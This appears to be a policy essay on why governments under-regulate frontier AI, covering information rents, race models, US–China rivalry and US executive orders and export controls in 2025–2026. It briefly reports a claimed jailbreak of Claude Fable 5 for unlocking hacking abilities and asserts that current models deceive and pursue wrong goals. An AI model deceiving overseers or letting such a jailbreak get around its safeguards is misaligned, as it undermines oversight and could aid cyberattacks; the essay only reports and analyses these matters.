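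That may be partly why Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses before announcing them. The companies and the government all wanted them fixed. A company's assessment of its own safety procedures is different, because a bad one could bring tighter rules. Voluntary reports often give these assessments in broad terms such as "low risk". The theory would predict this, but honest uncertainty would produce the same wording.

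Most safety reports mix facts that cannot be faked with claims that carry no penalty if false. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these as the two ends of a continuum. A benchmark score for a public model is near the first end, because outsiders can rerun the test. A description of an internal model is nearer the second, although a company caught lying would risk damage to its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit.

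### The price of candour

A government can offer a company something in return for the truth. In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), David Baron and Roger Myerson studied how a regulator can do this when it doesn't know a monopoly's costs. A firm with low costs can claim that its costs are high and ask for a higher price. To get an honest answer, the regulator has to leave the firm at least as much profit as it would make by lying. Economists call this extra profit an information rent.

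Suppose a government pays developers to meet a safety standard. Meeting it costs some developers 2 and others 6, and only the developers know which group they belong to. A payment of 6 persuades everyone to comply, but gives each low-cost developer a rent, or surplus over its costs, of 4. The government can reduce this rent by asking less of high-cost developers, for example by offering 3 for meeting half the standard, which costs the two groups 1 and 3. A low-cost developer could then gain 2 by pretending to have high costs, so the government must pay it 4 for meeting the full standard. Its rent falls from 4 to 2, but high-cost developers meet only half the standard. The regulator in Baron and Myerson's model faces the same trade-off between paying too much and requiring too little.

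A government would rarely pay cash for voluntary safety reports. It might instead promise to keep a report secret, or not to punish a company that admits to an incident. The second promise gives a careless company a rent, because the company escapes a penalty it would otherwise have risked. A government that offers nothing should expect to receive mainly information that companies are happy to share anyway. It could demand evidence instead, but *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that regulators usually have to prove non-compliance themselves, while trade-secret protections often stop them from seeing a model's inner workings and training.

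Companies also have to consider how a government will later use what they disclose. In planned economies, a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the following year, so managers had a reason to hold back output. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Similarly, an AI developer that reports an alarming test result may face a rule against the behaviour it reported, and one that describes an expensive precaution may see it made compulsory.

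Something like this has happened with safety frameworks. Winter and Bullock note that state transparency laws in California and New York in effect require documents similar to those frontier developers were already publishing voluntarily. A company that expects more such laws has a reason to make its next voluntary document vaguer. Governments could promise not to use reports against the companies that wrote them, but a new administration can drop its predecessor's policy, as Trump did with Biden's reporting requirements in 2025.

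The ratchet does not always discourage companies from being candid. A company that already takes an expensive precaution may want the law to impose the same cost on its competitors. Some leading AI companies have asked for mandatory audits, according to Winter and Bullock. The ratchet probably discourages candour most when the bad news would cost the reporting company more than its rivals.

### Waiting for evidence or preparing to collect it

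If companies do not volunteer the worst news, governments have to decide without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, while one that waits for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, but major laws usually take years.

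A government that cannot see the risk can wait to regulate. Supporters of waiting can point to the early internet, which the US government mostly left alone. Winter and Bullock contrast this with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping and became mostly obsolete when personal computers spread. A similar example in AI is California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 and that would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

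Winter and Bullock share this distrust of early rules but reject simply waiting. Under their strategy, "radical optionality", governments would use the time to build capacity. They would:

- require companies to report on their models and protect employees who raise concerns
- fund testing institutes and hire specialists
- help companies guard their models against theft

California's disclosure law is one such evidence-gathering measure. The case for starting now is that governments need years to find scarce experts and set up secure testing. If they wait until the danger is obvious, the institutions will not be ready in time.

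The word "radical" refers to how much governments should spend. Winter and Bullock argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless is worth paying for if AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They expect the burden on companies to be small. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The companies that commented on the rule did not object to the basic idea. In the worked example, such measures provide information worth 7 to 9 units and add almost nothing to C or R.

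Critics of the strategy worry that agencies with new powers will look for reasons to use them, or that a government will turn those powers against its opponents. Winter and Bullock answer the first concern with oversight by elected politicians. Because of the second, they leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals.

Another objection is that the evidence may come too late. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster about nine months before the public learned of the change. Winter and Bullock themselves accept that preparation may at some point no longer be enough.

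In the worked example, whether a government should wait depends on q, the probability that it learns whether the model is dangerous before any harm occurs. Suppose that a government that waits regulates only if it learns in time that the model is dangerous. With R = 0, the average loss is 0.8q + 10(1 − q) from waiting and 8 from regulating at once, so waiting is better if q is above about 22%. If the possible loss from the harm is 1,000 instead of 100, the average loss from waiting is 0.8q + 100(1 − q), and q has to be above about 93%. Waiting for evidence is therefore easy to defend for moderate harms but much harder for catastrophic ones, unless the government is nearly certain to learn of the danger in time.

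A government can raise q by building capacity. It can also pass a conditional rule in advance, which takes effect only if a stated event occurs, such as a model showing a particular dangerous ability in a test. Winter and Bullock suggest such rules, which remove the years of delay between finding the evidence and passing a law. The rules still depend on the test. If it caught only 20% of dangerous models, the rule would not take effect for the other 80%.

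## How rivalry between countries discourages oversight

The loss from falling behind, R, treated so far as a fixed number, depends on what the rival does. If two countries adopt the same rule, neither gains an advantage over the other and R is close to zero. If only one adopts it, that country bears the burden of the rule and may also fall behind. Each government therefore has to guess what the other will do.

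### A game between two states

In the earlier worked example, a country loses 8 if it regulates and 10 on average if it leaves models unregulated. Suppose that when only one of two countries regulates, it loses a further 5 by falling behind, while the other gains 1, for instance because companies move there. The table shows country A's losses. Country B faces the same choice.

| | B regulates | B holds back |
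|---|---|---|
| A regulates | 8 | 13 |
| A holds back | 9 | 10 |

A does best to match B's choice. If B regulates, A loses 8 by regulating and 9 by not regulating. If B does not regulate, A loses 13 by regulating and 10 by not regulating. The outcomes where both regulate and where neither does are both stable, but both countries prefer the first. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each country would accept the rule if it could be sure the other would too.

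If government A thinks government B will regulate with probability x, A's expected loss is 13 − 5x if it regulates and 10 − x if it holds back, so A regulates only if x is above 75%. Two governments that both want a rule can therefore both hold back, even if each thinks the other probably wants it too.

Promises to regulate do little to raise x. A is better off when B regulates, even if A does not (9 instead of 10), so a government that does not intend to regulate still gains by promising to. Such promises are not credible unless the other side can verify them.

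If holding back alone gains a country 5 instead of 1, its loss is only 5. Each country then does better to hold back whatever the other does, so both lose 10 when they could have lost 8. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Even complete trust would not help, because each country would break the agreement while certain that the other was keeping it, so they would need some penalty for cheating.

The problem is worse if one country's dangerous models can also harm the other. Both countries then lose more when neither regulates, but this doesn't give either one more reason to regulate, because its own rules don't cover the other's models.

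It is hard to tell from public statements which game the United States and China are playing, because a government in either game would say that it would regulate if the other did. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that Washington has rejected strict international caps on frontier models, arguing that authoritarian competitors would ignore them. That sounds like an assurance game, in which each side would regulate if it trusted the other to do the same. Beijing endorses general principles but warns against any framework that might contain its progress. Chatham House, a London policy institute, is more pessimistic, arguing that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses, and that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models.

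### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

A country's safety rules can be stricter or looser, and race models let each side choose how much safety to give up for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The teams could be companies or national projects.

Each team has a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

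A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and his co-authors calculated how much safety the teams would choose under three conditions. The value of each formula below is capped at 1.

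- No team knows any capability, including its own. All teams choose s = μ/(en), so safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises.
- Each team knows only its own capability, x. It chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the most risk.
- Every team knows every capability. The leading team's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ, and is s = Δ/e. A leader with a rival close behind takes almost no precautions.

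For two teams, the probability of disaster works out as follows.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It is usually most dangerous when every team's capability is known to all, a pattern they call "the curse of too much information". With full knowledge, a strong team will cut corners on safety if it sees a rival just behind it. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams cut corners, so a team that does so wins only if all the teams are weak. If winning depends much more on capability than on cutting corners, that is less likely than two teams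 being close. Full knowledge is not the most dangerous condition when enmity between teams is low and winning depends mainly on cutting corners.

The curse concerns what racers know about each other, and the model does not include a regulator, so it does not imply that a government is better off not knowing how dangerous an AI system is. But if governments set safety levels through their rules, the model predicts that those rules will be weakest when two countries know they are nearly level.

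### When luck matters

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. They studied two states, whose scores k₁ and k₂ are again capability minus safety. State 1 wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not enmity, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m = 1, 73% if m = 10 and more than 99% if m = 50.

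Public knowledge of capabilities has two effects in this model. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead when they discover they are close. In a highly decisive race, the second effect is stronger, which confirms the 2013 result. In a less decisive race, cutting safety slightly adds little to a state's chance of winning, so the first effect is stronger and openness reduces the danger. In the main simulation, which assumed high enmity, the result reversed at m = 6.

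Cases from the Cold War illustrate both effects. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in full public view, and the United States, which was close behind, sped up its own delayed programme. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. Secrecy backfired with long-range missiles. By 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of missiles by 1959. When the United States learned in 1961 that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. These cases show how the mechanism could work but do not test the model, because they were chosen as illustrations.

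Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races are less decisive early, when nobody knows which research will succeed, and more decisive once progress looks fast and predictable. By that reasoning, openness about AI capabilities was safer in 2023 than it is now. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published curves that show steady and recently rapid gains, which may convince governments that extra effort reliably produces progress.

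The models may also be wrong to assume that a state will calmly give up when it knows it is far behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were lagging in a simulated race chose the unsafe option more often, and that players also responded to their opponent's last move. A laboratory game is very different from government decision-making, but the result is a reason to doubt that a large, visible American lead would make China more cautious. Theory is also divided. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of risky technology races between states, a laggard holds off from using a dangerous technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile, but a wide gap becomes more dangerous when hostility is high.

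### When each side can respond

In these models each side chooses its safety level once, but real rivals can watch each other and react, which changes the value of information. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their development speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a full race, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

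If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, self-interest alone makes them keep pace with safety research. In between, either outcome is stable, as in the assurance game, and the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. The players are firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

Cooperation is harder to sustain if each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay. Suppose safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development and both firms are keeping pace with it. If one of them secretly races and the other notices six months later, the cheater has gained a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. When companies use models internally for longer before release, the delay grows and a cheater can gain more. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports a similar result from a model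 where firms decide when to stop developing a dangerous technology. Firms in the model push the technology further when they learn about their rivals later.

Information about capabilities can start a race or help to restrain one. If each side makes a single decision and cannot respond to the other, learning that its rival is close tempts it to cut back on safety. If the two sides are trying to hold each other to an agreed pace, each needs to see what the other is doing.

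### Companies that evade, leave or capture the regulator

Governments compete indirectly, by making rules for companies, which can respond in ways that weaken those rules. In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold analyse this as a sequence of moves. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies either comply or evade the rules. The government can then tolerate evasion or enforce the rules more strictly, including against companies abroad. Finally, companies can leave the market.

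A government may drop a rule early because it expects a result it does not want, such as companies withdrawing their products. Google and Meta withdrew from China rather than accept its censorship, and Meta and Apple have delayed AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. A threat to leave can work even if no company leaves. Only the company knows how much complying would cost, so legislators cannot tell whether the threat is serious.

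When several countries are involved, companies can also play them off against each other by moving activity to wherever the rules are weakest, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. A country that loosens its rules attracts investment and makes it harder for others to stay strict. In the two-state game, this is the gain a country gets by being the only one to hold back from regulating. Lancieri and colleagues interpret President Trump's deregulatory order of January 2025 as an invitation to such arbitrage.

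Regulatory capture happens when industry influence shifts policy away from the public interest. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about what capture could look like in American AI policy. Lancieri and colleagues see partial capture in Europe, where the French AI company Mistral helped shape the EU's position. Rivalry between countries makes capture easier because a national champion can present its own interest as the country's.

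Strict rules in one market sometimes spread to others. After the EU required phones to use USB-C chargers, Apple switched worldwide, since making two versions costs more than making one. Lancieri and his co-authors doubt that this "Brussels effect" will work for AI in the near future. They expect countries to act independently on matters they consider strategic, such as computing infrastructure, and to cooperate only where it clearly benefits them.

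### Who tells governments how close the race is

To decide whether to regulate, a government needs estimates of the danger, the cost of a rule (C) and the cost of falling behind (R). It gets some of its evidence on all three from the companies it might regulate. Suppose C is 8, R is 1 and the rule would prevent an expected loss of 10. The total cost is 9, so the government should adopt the rule. If companies persuade officials that R is 5, the total appears to be 13 and the government does not adopt it. Overstating C by 3 would have the same effect.

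Abiri collected companies' responses to the White House's 2025 request for advice on AI policy. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that state laws could hurt American competitiveness and security. Google wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models and argued that policy decisions would determine who won the global competition. Anthropic warned that American developers might have to move abroad if they could not get enough energy.

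These claims may all be sincere. Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful models quickly, which would give officials an independent source of information. But most of the claims about rivalry favour fewer rules, and officials have little information to check them against.

Foreign governments know even less than the US government about what American AI companies have built. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that as leading American companies keep their best systems private, even US allies will struggle to judge how close anyone is to human-level AI. China faces the same problem, and a government that doesn't know how advanced its rival's AI is may assume the worst, as the US Air Force did about Soviet missiles.

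Rivalry in turn widens the information gap. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. A company that fears Chinese spies has good reason to tell fewer people about its models, and this will leave out some regulators.

### Whether rules give away the lead

Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if three things are true: a country can turn a short period of faster development into a lasting lead, rules slow development enough to matter, and winning the race adds more to a country's security than lightly regulated AI takes away. He thinks all three are false. If every country acts on them anyway, each becomes less safe, an outcome he calls "mutually assured deregulation".

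His evidence on lasting leads comes from 2024 and early 2025. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% in 13 months. Newer figures also show a short lead. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

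The lead is longer in some areas. The research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models are six to seven months behind leading models in cyberattack skills (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). The difference in hardware is much larger. Epoch AI also estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026). This compares only two sites, but it suggests that China has kept close with far less computing power.

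Governments are arguing over the American lead but cannot measure it, because none of these estimates covers models that companies keep to themselves. OpenAI seems to have used one model internally for at least three months, as long as the gap Raschka measured. The true lead could therefore be much longer than three months, or shorter if Chinese developers are holding back more.

Both supporters and opponents of regulation can also cite a short lead. Abiri argues that a country that avoided regulation would be giving up lasting protection for a temporary advantage. An opponent could answer that a country only three months ahead has no time to spare. *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter essay from about 2023, defended regulation by arguing that the American lead was large enough to allow for it, an argument that is weaker now that the lead is short.

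A rule's effect on competition depends on how much time it takes. If the voluntary federal review delayed every release by its full 30 days, it would use up a third of a three-month lead. If companies ran the review alongside their own testing, it might add almost no delay. A reporting rule like the one proposed under Biden would hardly slow companies down.

### What rules have cost elsewhere

Abiri's evidence that rules need not slow development comes largely from other industries. A British scheme that lets financial firms test new products under supervision cut the time to approval by 40%. The US drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 to 9.9 months after Congress reformed the process. He also gives a counterexample, the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

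These cases show that good design and enough staff can make regulation faster, but it still takes time. A drug review of 9.9 months would be three times as long as the lead Raschka measured. Abiri is also arguing for a position and chose examples that support it.

China already regulates AI, although Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, once argued against American rules by saying that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to register their algorithms, pass security assessments and follow "core socialist values". Earlier rules cover algorithms that recommend content. By March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed registration.

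Abiri reports that Chinese regulators held up Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months, although they later approved most leading Chinese models within weeks. Chinese developers still narrowed the gap with American ones during this period. This is evidence against the claim that any binding rule makes a country fall behind, though they might have narrowed it faster without China's rules.

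China's rules differ from those that safety advocates want in the United States. They mainly control what chatbots tell the public, and they do not cover models that a company uses only internally. Beijing also loosened them to support development, dropping a draft requirement for blanket licensing from the final version. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes China's approach as strategically lenient. China's example shows that a country can regulate AI and stay competitive, but it gives little indication of whether China would match American rules on catastrophic risks.

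### The best case for holding back

The strongest argument for restraint in regulating AI is that someone will build powerful AI anyway, even if it is dangerous, so the choice is about who gets there first. If the leading country slows down alone, a less careful one may overtake it. A country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it later to work on safety. Supporters add that researchers need access to the most advanced models to learn how they fail, and that safety discoveries spread to everyone while the delay sets back only the country that slows down.

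*Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that racing uses up the time that safety research needs and pushes companies to assign their staff and AI systems to new capabilities instead of safety. A lead helps only if the leader eventually slows down, and a leader that fears losing its advantage may never think it is time to do so. Abiri adds that full access to models is not enough, because researchers already have it and current models still deceive and pursue the wrong goals.

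Both replies are persuasive if leads stay short, but weaker if AI starts to speed up AI research, because a small lead could then grow. The country with more computing power could run more AI researchers, so the hardware gap would matter more than it has so far. The recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining is consistent with this, but it could also be a one-time jump. If the lead does start to compound, falling behind will do a country more harm, mistakes will be more dangerous, and rules that both countries accept will be more necessary.

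Holding back on safety rules protects a country only if its companies can keep their models from its rivals. If a rival can copy or steal a dangerous model within months, deregulation exposes both countries to the danger without giving either a lead. The argument for holding back on safety rules therefore also supports strict security rules.

### Europe and Britain

Neither the EU nor the UK is close to leading the AI race, so their governments worry less about losing it than about investment, growth and access to American technology. Politicians use the word "competitiveness" for these two different concerns.

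According to Chatham House, France and Germany cited competitiveness during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, when they successfully lobbied for weaker requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. In April 2025, the European Commission emphasised competitiveness in its AI action plan and sought ways to reduce the Act's burden on smaller companies.

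The role of competitiveness in the later delays to some of the Act's duties is less clear. Chatham House attributes the EU's general turn away from safety to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and reluctance to stifle growth. This is an outside analysis of motives, and governments rarely admit to changing a law because an ally might retaliate.

The British government promised AI legislation and then delayed it. Abiri reports that policymakers worried that overly prescriptive rules might scare off investment. Chatham House finds that the government has concentrated on attracting American investment and making its business environment more like that of the United States. Both accounts point to concern about competitiveness, though more about attracting American investment than about competing with Chinese AI.

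American rivalry with China indirectly affects how allied countries regulate AI. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and cautioned European allies against working with authoritarian governments. An ally that depends on American models and investment may hold back from regulating to avoid a dispute with Washington, even if it never expected to win the AI race itself.

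## The United States in 2025 and 2026, from deregulation to early access

The United States has the leading AI developers and sees China as its rival, so its recent policy is a good test of how a government behaves when it lacks information about AI risks and fears falling behind. In January 2025 the federal government gave up its legal right to information about frontier models. In June 2026 it asked companies for early access to the models themselves, and ten days later it issued an order that took two models off the market.

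### The reporting duty and its repeal

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023. The order required reports on the largest models and placed requirements on large computing clusters and some cloud services for foreign customers, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). The reporting duty covered only models that posed a "serious risk" to security or related interests and met certain technical criteria, so most developers would not have had to report anything.

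Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence. Congress had not voted on the duty, so the next president could end it by executive order. Trump did so with Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term, and the White House (2025) notified Congress that March.

The Trump administration then moved to remove other constraints on AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a strategy of winning the AI race against China by removing obstacles to innovation. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a Biden rule on AI exports, and in December Trump signed an order against state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome.

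Rivalry is a weak reason for a government to give up information, though. A government that moderately fears its rival has more to gain from learning about models, and reporting is a small burden on companies. Repeal makes sense as a response to China only if officials saw reporting as a first step towards stricter rules, or would have left a model alone even after learning it was dangerous. Their conduct in 2026 suggests they would have intervened. A simpler explanation is that the new president disliked regulation and was undoing his predecessor's work.

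### How Claude Mythos Preview changed the debate

The policy held for more than a year. Then, in April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of zero-day flaws, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting that month. *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Bessent wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks and thought some were better protected than others.

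Officials began to consider checking models before release. Tom's Hardware reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order, and that an early draft would have made the checks mandatory. In Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), sources at the leading companies say they were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

The White House was already exercising some control informally. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the White House blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos Preview on national security grounds. Kahn calls this a kind of ad hoc licensing for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to tests by OpenAI and UK AISI, but officials did not look as closely at plans to widen access to it.

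Officials disagreed on what a formal system should look like. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep leading the testing, while the intelligence agencies wanted to lead it themselves. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested reviewing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, criticized the idea on social media, saying that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

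These months support the view that governments hold back from regulating partly because they cannot see the danger. Competition with China had not eased since January 2025, but officials now knew of a specific danger, which corresponds to a higher p in the worked example. They knew because Anthropic let some government testers examine the model and then published its results. If Anthropic had kept the model for its own use and told nobody, the old policy might well have continued.

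### The cancelled order of May 21

On May 20 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an executive order on AI the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026).

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the whole draft. Much of it concerned the government's own defences, such as stronger protection for federal networks, more cybersecurity staff and a Treasury-led clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Section 3 dealt with frontier models. The NSA director would decide which models were powerful enough at hacking to count as "covered". Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 90 days before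 releasing it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) added that nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing.

Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that the order might "get in the way of that lead". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* also quotes him as saying it "could have been a blocker". Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* points out that the order's text did not really support this description, since companies could decline to take part.

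David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto adviser in March, had attended briefings on the order that week. Kahn reports that Sacks at first indicated no opposition to voluntary testing. Sacks then called Trump and argued that a voluntary review would become licensing in practice, slow American companies and help China catch up. A future administration might also make the review compulsory. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* puts the call on Thursday morning, a few hours before the ceremony, while Gizmodo puts it on Wednesday night.

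It is less clear who else lobbied. Semafor reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had helped persuade the White House. They reportedly found allies in the vice president's office and at the National Economic Council, even though Hassett, its director, had just proposed something much stricter. Musk called a similar Washington Post report false. He said he had heard from Trump only after Trump declined to sign the order, and still did not know what was in it. Meta said Zuckerberg, too, had spoken to Trump only afterwards. Sacks's part is better established than Musk's or Zuckerberg's because more outlets describe his call, and in more detail.

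The industry was divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary review, while some companies pushed to cut the access period from 90 days to 14. Part of Trump's political base wanted stricter oversight than the draft proposed. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other supporters had written to the president that week asking that the government test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79% supported government testing before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security.

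There are also simpler explanations. Some of Nextgov's sources said several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote a source who said Trump "just hates regulation".

### What a 90-day review would have cost

A review that delayed every release by the full 90 days would have used up the American lead that Raschka measured in December 2026. But participation was voluntary, and a review that ran alongside a company's own tests would have caused much less delay.

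Staffing was a more practical problem. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. At that rate, the government would have had six models to examine at once if each review took 90 days, or two if each took 30.

A voluntary review also puts companies that join at a disadvantage, because they release their models later than competitors that stay out. A company might therefore reasonably prefer either no review or one that applied to everybody. Sacks's worry about a compulsory system was reasonable, because Section 3(c) could not bind a later president.

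Frazier and Rozenshtein thought these drawbacks were worth accepting. They warned that without a settled process, the White House would improvise one under political pressure when a dangerous model appeared, and would probably overreach.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, twelve days after the cancellation and without a ceremony. The lobbying firm BGR compared it with the May draft and found two notable differences. The final order cut the maximum period of access from 90 days to 30 and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the agencies had to consult.

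The table sets both versions beside Biden's order.

| | Biden's order (2023) | Draft of May 2026 | Order 14409 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes | No | No |
| What the government gets | Reports on training, security and safety tests | Access to the model | Access to the model |
| When | While training is planned or under way | Up to 90 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
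| Which models | Those above a public threshold of computing power | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Same as the draft |

Biden's order gave officials early information, but they had to rely on tests that the companies had run. Trump's order lets officials test a model themselves, though usually much later and only if the developer agrees. Contact can begin sooner if a developer chooses to ask whether a model still "under development" counts as covered. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that some of the other tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's, which Trump had rescinded.

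The threshold concerns only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might fall outside the review. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) similarly concludes that the policy focuses on cybersecurity and national security instead of broader AI safety. One might expect this focus from a government that had recently learned about one danger posed by one model.

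*Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who called the order a step in the right direction. But the NSA director has discretion over which models to review, and Londoño feared that the government could use that discretion against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic.

Section 3(c) is unchanged from the draft. It prevents officials from using the section on frontier models as legal authority for a licensing system, but it does not rule out the government stopping a release. Section 5 leaves agencies' powers under other laws unchanged, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

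Opinions differed on who had won. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the shorter review the industry's latest victory. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought it only a minor win. He thought Sacks had won a battle by delaying the order but "lost the war", because Trump had signed practically the same document. The White House insisted that it was not overseeing all new models, and said such oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

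### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department imposing export controls on its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the company now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

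In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. Kim (2026) reports this in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, citing Reuters, which had obtained a copy. According to press accounts summarised by Mayer Brown, an American company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way to bypass the safeguards and use the models' hacking abilities.

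Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter did not explain the concern in any detail and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. According to the company, this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

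The US government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, along with UK AISI and private organisations. They and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours on the tests, and nobody found a general method for unlocking the model's dangerous abilities. Officials still had doubts about the model after this early access, and Anthropic had to guess what the government believed it had found. Outsiders could not judge who was right, because neither the letter nor the evidence was public.

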